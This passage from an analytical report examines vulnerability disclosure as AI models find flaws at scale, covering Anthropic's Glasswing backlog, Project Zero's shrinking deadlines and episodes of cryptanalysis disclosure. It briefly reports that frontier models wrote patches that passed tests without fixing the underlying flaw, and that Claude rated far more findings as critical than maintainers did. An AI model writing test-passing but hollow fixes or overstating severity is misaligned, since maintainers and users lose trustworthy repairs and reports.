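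| OpenAI | No fixed time | May publish without consent | No fixed time |

A deadline works only if vendors believe the finder will keep to it. In June 2026 VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities, noted that 10 of Anthropic's findings had passed the 90-day limit without publication and that another 168 would reach it within a month. Anthropic acknowledged in November that some serious flaws were still unpublished after 90 days. It gave the software's maintainers 30 more days and said it would then publish the reports under the new policy.

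### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Many of these reports come from Anthropic's work around Project Glasswing, launched on April 7, 2026. The programme gives selected companies and open source organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos model to search for flaws. At first, partners could not share their findings outside the programme. According to Quartz (2026), the partners had asked for confidentiality, partly because they feared publicity would make them targets. Anthropic relaxed the rule in May after lawmakers and others argued that smaller organisations were losing out, much as smaller cloud companies had with Meltdown.

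Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the open source part of this work. If Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and fixes it quietly, nobody else can count it. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard for the open source part, and the figures for November 2 appear below.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
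| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

The first bottleneck is human review. Outside firms had checked only about 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic had not yet reported all the flaws the firms had confirmed. The second is repair, since maintainers had released fixes for about 12% of the reports. However, 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without the firms' check and may include false alarms.

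VulnCheck counted 217 fixed flaws from the same data, compared with Anthropic's 629. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, describes VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public ledger, which had 7,349 entries. Removing 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings left 5,276. The ledger listed 217 of these as fixed, 4,866 as reported to maintainers and 193 as not yet reported. Anthropic's count is higher because it includes every flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never answered the report, while VulnCheck used the status in the ledger.

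Even the higher figure leaves most of the reports without a known fix. Some of the backlog is new. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) shows the ledger grew by 4,613 entries between September 8 and November 2, so many maintainers may have had only weeks to respond. But the number marked as fixed rose by just 15 in that time, which suggests maintainers were not resolving older reports quickly either.

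Duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600 over the same two months. VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity sees this as a sign that other people are finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. His interpretation fits the duplicate reports that Linux's maintainers described. However, Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches, so part of the jump may come from delays in recording duplicates.

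A small project can receive too many reports to handle them all privately. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 whose results Garrity counted, they had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed 6 as low severity and still had 9 to assess. Cornelißen reports that since October 26, 2026, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, because it receives too many from all sources. Anyone can read these reports before there is a fix, so the maintainers have in effect given up the embargo for lesser flaws in order to keep it for serious ones.

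Anthropic has tried to give maintainers more control with OSS Scanner, which periodically scans the code of projects that ask for it (*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026). This avoids Anthropic's queue for human review, but the maintainers then have to sort the real flaws from the false alarms.

Large vendors can fix many more flaws. In October 2026 Microsoft released fixes for over 1,400 flaws in one month. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) compares this with 1,261 in all of 2020, previously the company's record year. Microsoft credited language models with finding so many. It fixed another 1,093 in November, which brought the year's total above 5,100, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026). A year earlier it had averaged around 100 a month.

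The shortage of fixes is worst where a few volunteers maintain the code. Microsoft's customers are instead short of testing time, because their security staff often test updates before installing them across a network. A month with 1,400 fixes gives them far more to test, and while they test, their machines remain exposed to flaws that Microsoft has just announced.

Few of these flaws lead to a known attack. VulnCheck counted 93,450 CVEs published in 2026 by early November. Over roughly the same period, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added only 217 flaws to its list of those known to have been exploited (the match with the number of fixes in Anthropic's ledger is a coincidence). VulnCheck found evidence of attacks on just 2 of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic. These counts exclude undetected attacks, but they suggest that a security team can remove much of its risk by installing the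 right few updates first.

### What a patch gives away

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, then exploit that flaw on machines whose owners have not yet installed the patch. They can compare the program before and after the update, and the changed lines show where the mistake is. Withholding the written explanation makes this harder, but the vendor can't withhold the patch itself without leaving everyone exposed.

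Open source projects often reveal a fix even earlier, when developers add it to the public code before shipping a new version. Schoen measured the time between these two steps for 75 flaws in three browser projects.

| Browser project | Days from report to public fix | Days from public fix to release |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 5.3 | 24.6 |
| Firefox | 16.6 | 21.1 |
| WebKit | 11.6 | 61.1 |
| All three | 8.8 | 37.3 |

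On average, an attacker who watched the public code had more than five weeks before users could install the fix. Firefox's developers hold back security fixes to shorten this period, which is partly why their first number is higher. These figures date from 2019 to 2021, when finding the important changes among thousands took a skilled person a long time.

Project Zero now believes that AI has removed most of the delay between patch and exploit. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that attackers can work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that assuming no delay is "a reasonable, though imperfect, model". The team has long experience of writing exploits, but Silvanovich gives no measurements. RAND's median of 22 days for writing an exploit dates from before language models.

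A 2024 experiment gives some indirect support. Researchers at the University of Illinois gave GPT-4 public descriptions of 15 known flaws, and it exploited 87% of them. Without the descriptions, it exploited 7%. The experiment tested whether published information lets a model attack a system, but did not measure how quickly an attacker could turn a patch into an exploit. It also used a model that is now far behind the best, so it probably understates the current risk. Most flaws attract no known attacks, so instant exploitation isn't typical, but a defender can't tell in advance which patch someone will study.

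Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends that organisations patch applications exposed to the internet within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available. Few organisations could test 1,400 updates in a day, so following this advice means either installing updates automatically or having a good way to choose which ones can wait.

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether to wait after a patch before publishing details of the flaw. Project Zero dropped its 30-day wait in November 2026, because Silvanovich thinks it gives users "a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic shortened its wait from 45 days to 30 but kept it, to give users time to install the fix. They disagree because they focus on different attackers. A capable group with a good model can work from the patch, so the delay doesn't stop it. Less skilled attackers, who are far more numerous,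 may need the written explanation, but they too can now ask a model for help.

AI could also help by writing the fixes, which Anthropic gives as one reason vendors can work faster, but the evidence so far is discouraging. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious and complicated flaws under a range of conditions. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing what the program did, and few patches met that standard. The models often blocked only some of the routes, or wrote code that passed the tests without correcting the underlying mistake.

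An incomplete patch can be worse than a late one, because it draws attention to the flaw while leaving it exploitable. We can't judge from six difficult cases how well models handle ordinary bugs, which make up most of the backlog. But those cases are a reason to keep an experienced engineer in charge of serious bugs, and that takes time a 30-day deadline may not allow.

### Shorter deadlines, longer ones, or deadlines by severity

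Project Zero will shorten its deadline from 90 days to 60 on February 2, 2027, and to 30 on January 3, 2028. It will publish on the due date whether or not there is a patch, a rule simple enough for both sides to automate. The team used to discuss with each vendor whether a bug was really fixed. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and Silvanovich says such negotiations are becoming unmanageable.

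The vendors who receive most of Project Zero's reports objected that an immediate change would expose users to unfixed flaws while vendors were still improving their processes. They also worried that engineers would fix Project Zero's bugs ahead of more serious ones that had no deadline. A vendor that sees no chance of meeting a deadline may also stop trying. Silvanovich accepted that an embargo still has some short-term benefit and chose the gradual schedule for this reason. The gradual schedule doesn't fully address the worry about priorities, because Project Zero's bugs will still have deadlines in 2028 and many others won't.

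A longer deadline helps an overloaded vendor only if the vendor is going to catch up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project receives 100 valid reports a month, can fix 60, and handles them in order. The queue grows by 40 a month. After 1.5 months it holds 60 reports, so a new one waits a month and the project begins to miss a 30-day deadline. It would begin to miss a 90-day deadline when the queue reached 180, after 4.5 months. The extra two months of deadline postpone the missed deadlines by three months. To catch up, the project needs more people to write fixes, better tools, or fewer reports that turn out to be harmless.

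When a project can't fix every flaw in time, someone has to decide which to fix first. Anthropic gives serious flaws the shorter deadline so that vendors deal with them sooner. Silvanovich rejects this approach, arguing that severity affects how much harm a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. That is a good reason not to assume that a minor flaw will stay secret for longer. But expected harm depends on both severity and the likelihood of discovery, so a vendor that can fix only one of two equally discoverable flaws this month should fix the more dangerous one. Project Zero can use a single deadline partly because it tries to report only flaws with a substantial security impact, while a laboratory that reports everything its models find has to do more to prioritize its reports.

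Severity ratings are also unreliable. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If Anthropic relied on its model's ratings, nearly every flaw would fall under the 30-day rule. Anthropic says it will generally defer to the maintainer, which makes the ratings more realistic but lets an overworked maintainer gain 15 days by rating a flaw as moderate. The new deadlines also won't apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed, which may exclude much of the current backlog.

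The severity of a flaw is also a poor guide to how long it takes to repair. A critical mistake in one line of code may take an afternoon to fix, whereas Meltdown took seven months and still went badly. Each organisation with a fixed deadline allows for slow repairs. Project Zero says it will continue to grant rare exceptions like the one for Meltdown and Spectre. Anthropic will negotiate the date for flaws in critical infrastructure or flaws that require changing a technical specification, and CERT/CC has a similar exception for changes to a standard. A weakness in a widely used encryption algorithm would probably qualify for an exception under all three policies, none of which sets a maximum time for such a case.

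## Publishing cryptanalysis in full

Academic cryptographers rarely set such deadlines. A researcher who finds a weakness in an encryption algorithm normally posts a paper online that includes the method. The algorithm's users find out at the same time as everyone else.

### Why cryptographers publish

Nobody has proved that the algorithms in everyday use are secure. The main evidence for their security is that capable people have spent years trying to break them and failed. Anyone can design a system that they can't break themselves, so NIST now chooses many of its standards through open competitions in which researchers attack one another's designs. Thomas Peyrin, who worked on attacks against SHA-1, said in a Nanyang Technological University press release (2020) that more analysis of a design gives people more confidence in using it. Keeping successful attacks secret would undermine this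 evidence, because users would mistake a lack of published attacks for a sign of strength.

There is often no single vendor to tell about an attack on an algorithm, and the first attack is usually far from practical, so a criminal gains little by reading about it. Researchers also have a personal reason to publish, even when the public would be safer if they waited. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin points out in *Companies, Courts, and Computer Security* (2008) that publication is the only way academics are really "paid".

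Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, restated the case for openness in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* on December 4, 2026, two days after the US government's announcement. She argues that people should trust a system because it has withstood rigorous scrutiny and its designers can respond to new discoveries. AI gives researchers another way to test systems and design stronger ones. Mathematical discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries.

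But Goldwasser does not ask researchers to publish every attack immediately. Goldwasser calls responsible disclosure "essential" for discoveries that could threaten deployed systems, particularly when defenders need time to assess them and respond, and welcomes closer coordination between AI laboratories, security agencies and academic cryptographers. The article objects to slowing the research itself. This position would allow researchers to delay publishing an attack on a widely used system, and to publish an attack immediately if nobody uses the system yet.

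The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells products for computing on encrypted data. Such products generally rely on lattice cryptography, so the company benefits if customers remain confident in lattices. This is a reason to be somewhat cautious about the article's reassurance that deployed systems are safe. It matters less for the argument about scrutiny, because scrutiny would also expose the company's own products to attack.

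Open research has found serious weaknesses in widely used systems, but users have often been slow to act on them. The table gives the dates for two hash functions, MD5 and SHA-1, and for SIKE, a proposed post-quantum system.

| System | First major public result | Delay in releasing details | First practical attack | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | Collisions in 2004, after earlier warnings in 1993 and 1996 | Until 2005 for the first method; 71 days for the 2008 method and 168 for its code | December 2008: a forged certificate authority | Major certificate authorities stopped by mid-2009; attackers still exploited it in 2012 |
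| SHA-1 | February 2005: a theoretical attack | A few months for the paper; 90 days for the 2017 code | February 2017: the first collision | Browsers began rejecting it in 2017; NIST's final date is the end of 2030 |
| SIKE | July 2022 | None | July 2022, in the same paper | Its designers withdrew their support in 2022, before wide use |

### MD5 and the forged certificate authority

A collision is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint. It is dangerous because a digital signature normally covers a file's fingerprint, so a signature on one file is also valid for the other. In 2004 the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published collisions for MD5, then used across the internet. By 2008 an ordinary PC could produce simple collisions in seconds.

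Many companies kept using MD5 because nobody had shown that these collisions could do much harm in practice. On December 30, 2008, seven researchers announced at a conference in Berlin that they had used a collision to forge the credentials of a certificate authority, one of the companies that vouch for the identity of websites (Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, *MD5 considered harmful today*, 2008). Every common browser trusted the forgery. Anyone holding it could have impersonated any secure website, including that of a bank whose own certificate did not use MD5. The team spent about $700 on test certificates and ran the calculation on about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles.

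The researchers gave their forged certificate an expiry date in August 2004, so it would not work on a computer with the correct date, and they kept its private key secret. They published the certificate itself so that others could verify the result, but withheld the improvements that had made the attack practical. They estimated that an experienced team would need at least a month to repeat the work. They then released the details in stages, although the basic theory had been public since 2007. The paper describing the method came out on March 11, 2009, and the code on June 16, once the major certificate authorities had stopped using MD5.

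Six certificate authorities were still using MD5 in 2008, according to a mailing-list summary of *MD5 considered harmful today* (Finney, 2008). Of the 30,000 certificates the researchers had collected, about 9,000 used MD5, and RapidSSL had issued 97% of those. The problem was much simpler to fix than most cryptographic weaknesses because RapidSSL's owner, VeriSign, could prevent most new MD5 certificates by changing its own systems, and browsers already supported the replacement.

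VeriSign had been slow to make that change for RapidSSL, but did so as soon as the attack became public. IT World Canada's *Rogue SSL certificate exploit puts VeriSign on the spot* reports that VeriSign's Tim Callan was frustrated that nobody had contacted the company before the demonstration. Alexander Sotirov, one of the researchers, told the security site Liquidmatrix that this was inaccurate, and that the team had warned VeriSign before the talk and strongly advised it to stop using MD5. According to Bellovin, the warning came through Microsoft. The team had briefed browser makers in advance under a confidentiality agreement because it feared that somebody would sue to stop the talk.

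Three years later, in May 2012, researchers discovered Flame, spy software that spread by posing as a Windows update. Its makers had exploited a weakness in MD5 to obtain a signature that Windows accepted as Microsoft's. Microsoft had known about the weakness and had been moving to better hash functions since at least 2008, but had missed this use of MD5. Lemos (2012), in *Flame Exploited Long-Known Flaw in MD5 Certificate Algorithm*, reports that Venafi, a company that sells certificate management, found nearly every company still using MD5.

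Marc Stevens, one of the 2008 team, found that Flame used a previously unknown variant of the attack. CWI, the Dutch national research institute for mathematics and computer science, announced his analysis. Stevens had at first assumed that Flame used the version the team made public in June 2009. Withholding the 2009 code for longer would therefore probably not have stopped Flame's makers, although they may have learned something from the published theory. Stevens made the discovery with his own forensic software, which recognises files produced by such attacks, so public research helped outsiders work out what had happened even though it did not prevent Flame.

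### SHA-1, from theory to collision

Many of MD5's users moved to SHA-1, which turned out to have a similar weakness. In February 2005, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier reported in *SHA-1 Broken* (Schneier, 2005) that Wang and two colleagues had found a theoretical attack on SHA-1. Their paper was not yet generally available, and Schneier said he couldn't tell whether the attack was real, though the research team was reputable.

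The researchers in effect gave a warning without details, though they had not planned to. Schneier's *SHA Cryptanalysis Paper Online* suggests that they had misunderstood a conference rule against prior publication. Over the next few months, readers wrote to Schneier asking for the paper. Some questioned the result because there was no documentation, even though the team was well known and Schneier, a respected expert who had seen a copy, could vouch for the team.

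Wang, Yin and Yu (2005) estimated that finding a SHA-1 collision would take about 2^69 steps, 2,048 times fewer than the expected 2^80. In *Cryptanalysis of SHA-1*, Schneier (2005) told ordinary users not to panic, because nobody was about to forge signatures. He also predicted that other researchers would improve the attack, and quoted another cryptographer's advice that it was time to "walk, but not run".

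NIST's 2010 deadline for abandoning SHA-1 signatures slipped. NIST's *Hash Functions* (2022) records that in September 2012 the agency was still telling federal offices to stop using them. Leurent and Peyrin write in *SHA-1 is a Shambles* that NIST did not forbid the signatures until the end of 2013.

Meanwhile the attack became cheaper. In 2015 Stevens and two co-authors warned that a collision might cost only $75,000 to $120,000 in rented computing. On February 23, 2017, CWI and Google announced that they had produced one. Google's *Announcing the first SHA1 collision* (2017) puts the total at about 9.2 quintillion (2^63) SHA-1 computations. That was more than 100,000 times faster than trying inputs at random, but it still took 6,500 years of processor time and 110 years of graphics-processor time, spread over many machines.

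The team published a technical paper and, as proof, two PDF files with the same fingerprint. It held back the code for making more such pairs for 90 days, following Google's policy for software flaws. It also released a free tool that detects files made with the attack, building on the line of research that Stevens had used on Flame. Google added this protection to Gmail. The developers of Git, which tracks changes to code and relies heavily on SHA-1, adopted a similar detector while they worked on a replacement. Such tools can protect users who have not yet migrated, and people who understand the attack are best placed to write them.

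Ninety days was not enough for everyone to replace SHA-1. In January 2020 Leurent and Peyrin published a more dangerous kind of collision, which could transfer a signature from one person's encryption key to another's. They estimated that this kind would cost about $45,000, although their own calculation cost $75,000, and that the simpler kind would now cost $11,000. They had told the makers of some affected software first, including the developers of OpenSSL on December 14, about three weeks before the paper came out. They said they would release their code only once protections were more widespread.

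### Did users wait for a demonstration?

The record for MD5 suggests that many did. The 2004 collisions were public for more than four years, yet RapidSSL stopped using MD5 only after somebody forged a certificate authority's certificate. VeriSign says that a phase-out was already under way and due to finish by the end of January 2009. If so, the demonstration brought the change forward by about a month. But Bellovin allows a year to plan such a change and another to carry it out, and on that schedule VeriSign would have finished by 2006.

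The theoretical attack on SHA-1 had more effect. NIST set its first deadline 11 years before anyone produced a collision, and Google Chrome's developers announced a gradual phase-out in 2014. When researchers produced the first collision in February 2017, browsers were already due to start marking SHA-1 certificates as insecure that year. Website owners had to switch or lose visitors, whether or not they had read the research. The theoretical attack mattered mainly because it gave browser makers grounds to impose a deadline.

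SHA-1 lasted longer where nobody had that power. In their 2020 paper, Leurent and Peyrin cite scans showing that about 17% of servers running SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers, still used SHA-1 to sign part of the connection. Among top-level internet domains, such as those for countries, 18% used it in the system that protects domain names from forgery. The figure for the million most popular websites was 3%. Leurent and Peyrin attribute the slow retirement to the expense of migration, the difficulty of exploiting simple collisions and the decade that passed before anyone computed one.

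Demonstrations did persuade some of these holdouts. The developers of GnuPG, an encryption program, made its modern version reject SHA-1 signatures after hearing from Leurent and Peyrin. OpenSSL's developers tightened its default settings, and the developers of OpenSSH, the most common SSH program, announced that they would soon disable SHA-1 signatures. The researchers could contact these projects directly. Progress was slower elsewhere. When NIST set its final 2030 deadline in December 2022, it gave companies eight years to submit updated products for government approval.

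There is no comparison group, so none of this shows how long retirement would have taken if the researchers had kept quiet. CWI and Google (2017) concluded that the industry had moved too slowly despite repeated warnings. Still, SHA-1's users had 12 years between the theoretical attack and the first collision. An AI system that took a weakness from theory to demonstration in a few weeks would remove most of that time. The demonstration would persuade people to migrate, but attackers could use the weakness before the migration was finished.

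### Attacks on systems before wide use

SIKE was a candidate in NIST's competition for post-quantum standards. It descended from a design published in 2011, and its short keys made it attractive. On July 5, 2022, NIST moved it into a further round of evaluation. On July 30, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted a paper showing how to recover its private keys. Their program took about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor to break the smallest version that SIKE's designers had proposed to NIST.

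The researchers published the method and the code immediately, and they had little reason to wait. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on some real internet traffic in 2019, but the experiment also encrypted each connection with an established system, so breaking SIKE alone would not have exposed the data. Its designers accepted the result and said nobody should use the system. Other cryptographers extended the attack to further versions within weeks.

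The break of SIKE was a success for open cryptanalysis, but it also weakens the claim that surviving public scrutiny makes a system safe. The underlying design had been public for 11 years, and researchers broke it within a month of NIST advancing it. If the competition had moved faster, SIKE might have been in wide use by then. Two other researchers, Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale, independently found a related attack and posted it in August 2022. This is a little evidence that mathematicians rediscover each other's results, so a long embargo might not have kept the weakness secret.

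Anthropic followed the same practice in July 2026, after its Mythos model found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature system. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK was one of nine candidates in the third round of another NIST competition, and that Anthropic released technical papers and material for reproducing the work. HAWK's designers checked the attack and withdrew their system, because restoring its security would have required larger keys and eliminated its main advantage, speed.

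Anthropic also published an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the standard method for encrypting data. The attack covered seven of the cipher's ten rounds, or stages, and was still impractical, so no software needed to change. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* warns that flaws in widely used algorithms could put billions of people at risk, but neither of these results affected a system in use. Because the papers were public, outsiders could evaluate the results without relying only on Anthropic's description. The cryptographer Matthew Green published an assessment the next day, *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), which judged the two very different in quality.

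### A false alarm about lattices

On April 10, 2024, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a paper that appeared to give a fast quantum algorithm for an important lattice problem. NIST was about to finalise standards that depended on lattice problems being hard for quantum computers. Chen noted that the algorithm did not break those standards, because it applied only to an easier range of the problem. But if it was correct, a better version might break them.

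Specialists in lattices and quantum computing began reading the paper immediately. Within eight days two of them, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick, had independently found the same error in one step. Chen added a note to the paper saying that he did not know how to fix it. The main claim no longer held, and NIST published the standards that August.

Few people could have checked this paper, because doing so required knowledge of two difficult fields. Publication let those people find it without anyone having to choose them in advance. A private review might also have caught the error, but if it had not, the reviewers could have given governments and companies a mistaken warning that outsiders had no way to correct.

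Many experts lost a week of work to the alarm, and it gave organisations a reason to doubt the new standards. A company that cancelled its migration in response would have been less safe, because it would have stayed on older systems that a large quantum computer is known to break. Waiting eight days would have done it almost no harm. False alarms may become more disruptive if AI models produce many long, plausible proofs, because few people can check them. Computer-checked proofs can reduce this work, but someone still has to confirm that the computer checked the right statement.

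### Gidney's estimate for RSA-2048

A resource estimate can shorten the threat timeline without giving anyone an attack they can run. In 2019 Craig Gidney, a researcher at Google, and Martin Ekerå calculated that breaking RSA-2048, a common form of public-key encryption, would take a quantum computer with 20 million qubits (its basic units) eight hours. In May 2025 Gidney published a new estimate of less than one million qubits running for less than a week.

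The two estimates assume the same hardware speed and reliability, so the improvement came entirely from better methods. These reduced the size of the machine needed but not the total amount of work. The 2019 estimate comes to 160 million qubit-hours (20 million qubits for 8 hours), while one million qubits running for a full week would use 168 million. Size matters more to defenders, because the first machine able to break RSA will probably be as small as its builders can make it, and its owner may be willing to wait a week for a valuable key.

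How far this moves the threat timeline depends on how quickly quantum computers grow. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of usable qubits doubles every year. A 20-fold reduction saves log₂(20) ≈ 4.3 doublings, so the attack becomes possible about 4.3 years sooner. If doubling takes two years, it becomes possible about 8.6 years sooner. In the earlier example of Mosca's inequality, an organisation that expected the attack in 12 years would now expect it in about 7.7 years with yearly doubling, or 3.4 years with doubling every two years.

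Gidney published the full method, which let other researchers check the calculation and gave standards bodies a reason to keep to their schedules. He supported NIST's draft plan to discourage vulnerable systems after 2030 and forbid them after 2035, although he did not expect a quantum computer large enough to break RSA by 2030. The risk of publishing was small, since the largest quantum computers of the time had roughly a thousand qubits and much higher error rates than he assumed in his estimate. Publication would have given a government secretly building such a machine a better plan for using it, but it also gave RSA's users years of notice. In 2026, by contrast, Google withheld the quantum circuits behind a similar estimate.

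### Vendors that went to court

Some cryptographic systems do have a single vendor, and vendors have asked courts to stop publication. In March 2008 researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands told the Dutch government and the chip maker NXP that they could break MIFARE Classic. The chip was in hundreds of millions of travel and access cards, including London's Oyster card and the new Dutch public transport card. NXP had kept the encryption algorithm secret, so it had never gone through the public testing that NIST's standards undergo. The researchers planned to present their paper that October.

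NXP asked a court in Arnhem to block publication, arguing that the paper would help criminals and that its customers needed more time to replace their systems. The court refused in July. It gave heavy weight to freedom of expression and the public interest in knowing about the chip's weaknesses, and held that any damage to NXP came from selling a flawed chip rather than from the paper. The researchers published in October as planned, seven months after their warning, which gave operators enough time to add other checks but not to replace every card and reader.

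An English court reached the opposite decision about Megamos Crypto, a chip that Volkswagen and other manufacturers used in many models to stop a car from starting without the right key. Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Barış Ege found weaknesses in it and told the chip's maker in November 2012, nine months before they planned to present their work. In June 2013 the High Court in London granted Volkswagen and the defence company Thales a temporary injunction. The judge accepted that the research had public value but thought publishing it would make cars easier to steal. He was also troubled that the researchers had obtained the secret algorithm from a program sold online, whose makers had probably acquired it improperly.

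The paper came out in August 2015, after the two sides agreed to remove one sentence. The researchers had earlier refused to publish an edited version. The two-year delay probably did little to protect existing cars. Manufacturers could use a better chip in new models, but they could not repair the old ones with a software update. Criminals willing to do the analysis themselves could already get the most important thing they needed, the algorithm, from a program on sale since 2009. The delay also kept the details from car owners.

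Legal threats can also reduce the warning vendors receive. The MD5 team made its confidentiality agreements with browser makers in 2008, the same year NXP went to court. Bellovin thought the researchers' caution was reasonable because they could not know how VeriSign would react, and he called for laws to protect people who report such flaws.

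## Expert review before publication: the 2026 lattice papers

Anthropic gave drafts of its November 2026 lattice papers to outside cryptographers and the US government, waited two weeks, and then published everything at once. This was a middle course between immediate publication and a long embargo. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) gives most of the timetable.

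| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| November 16 | Anthropic shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government |
| November 28 | The press reported rumours of major cryptographic findings at AI laboratories |
| November 29 | A new panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), became publicly known |
| November 30 | Anthropic published four papers, and CIRG published its own assessment |
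| December 3 | NIST issued a statement on the research |

Anthropic had handled its attack on HAWK, the proposed signature system, similarly that summer. It told HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to government and industry partners, and notified NIST's public mailing list when it released the results. HAWK's designers could judge that attack, but the lattice papers concerned a whole family of mathematical problems with no single owner, so Anthropic needed other people to judge what those results meant.

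### What the papers established

A lattice is a regular grid of points. Lattice cryptography uses grids with hundreds of dimensions and relies on the difficulty of problems such as finding the grid point closest to a given position. Structured lattices have a repeating algebraic pattern, which makes keys smaller and calculations faster. Without this pattern, unstructured lattices are less efficient but may be harder to attack. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards use structured lattices: ML-KEM, for establishing shared keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures.

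One of the four papers gives a quantum algorithm that solves some structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, so the number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. For example, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2^256 to 2^512 for an attack that takes 2^n steps, but only from 2^64 to 2^81 for one that takes n^(log₂ n) steps. These figures show the rate of growth and leave out the other factors in the actual computation required, which are enormous.

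CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that attacking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. NIST intended the smallest version of ML-KEM to be about as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, which takes up to 2^128 guesses. The new attack would have to become 2^872 times more efficient to reach even that level. If researchers made it a million times more efficient every year, that would take more than 43 years. But cryptanalysis doesn't progress so evenly, and a single new idea could greatly reduce the number of operations needed.

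The result is also hard to apply to the standards because of how they scale. The attack's theoretical advantage appears as each structured component of the lattice gets larger, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA fix that size at 256 and become stronger by adding components. In CIRG's formula for the running time, the exponent also grows with the number of components, so adding them still makes the attack much slower.

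The other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. Anthropic also told the reviewers that it had found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system.

### What the review group added

CIRG has 21 members from universities, research institutes and companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to CIRG, it advises on disclosing a break, communicating with the people affected and preparing for future breaks. Its members serve in a personal capacity. They include Matthew Green, who had assessed Anthropic's HAWK and AES results in July.

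The review's most immediate contribution was an independent estimate of how much computation the attack would need. The reviewers used AI models to make the attack as efficient as they could and then made assumptions that favoured the attacker, so their figure of 2^1000 is a lower limit. Anthropic had already concluded that the attack was impractical, but a bank or a government had little reason to rely on the finder's word alone.

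Otto reports that Anthropic tested the method and concluded that it could not become a real-world threat. But CIRG thought it reasonable to expect improvements in the near future, and left open whether they would reduce the computation needed to break the standards. CIRG's position is easier to defend, because tests of the method cannot rule out improvements that nobody has thought of yet.

CIRG did not say that its members had verified every proof. The Record (*AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, 2026) reports that the proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. This makes a hidden error like the one in Yilei Chen's 2024 paper much less likely. But checking the proofs doesn't settle whether a hospital should change its plans, so the reviewers' time was probably better spent on costs and advice.

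The main advice was to keep migrating to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older systems with far fewer resources. A machine just large enough, by Gidney's estimate, to break RSA-2048 would need longer than the sun's remaining lifetime to finish the lattice attack.

CIRG also recommended using the highest security level that each application can support. Higher levels require larger keys. Moving from the smallest version of ML-KEM to the largest increases the public key from 800 bytes to 1,568, which makes little difference for a browser but may matter for a small sensor. The group also encouraged hybrids, which combine systems based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both, and repeated the usual advice on cryptographic agility.

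CIRG strongly recommended that standards bodies give priority to standardising additional systems with diverse designs, even if those systems are somewhat less efficient. NIST has already chosen HQC, which does not use lattices, as a backup for key establishment, and it has a signature standard, SLH-DSA, based on hash functions. But there are few well-tested alternatives, and most are slower or need more space. If somebody found a practical attack on structured lattices, organisations would need those alternatives immediately, but NIST's competitions take years.

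### Why failed attacks are worth reporting

In its last recommendation, CIRG asked the AI laboratories to share which attacks they had tried, which systems had resisted them and how much effort they had spent on each. Academic journals rarely publish failed attacks, so a defender who sees no published attack on a system can't tell whether experts never tried to break it or tried hard and failed, which would justify much more confidence in it.

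The amount of effort matters because a brief search would probably miss a flaw even if there were one. Suppose that a system has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and that a laboratory's search would find the flaw, if it exists, with probability d. If the search finds nothing, the remaining chance of a flaw is

0.1(1 − d) / (1 − 0.1d).

| Chance that the search finds an existing flaw (d) | Chance of a flaw after the search fails |
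|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

The figures are invented, but they show why a laboratory's statement that it "found nothing" is nearly useless unless the laboratory describes its search. An afternoon's search hardly changes the estimate, but a thorough one could justify choosing one system over another.

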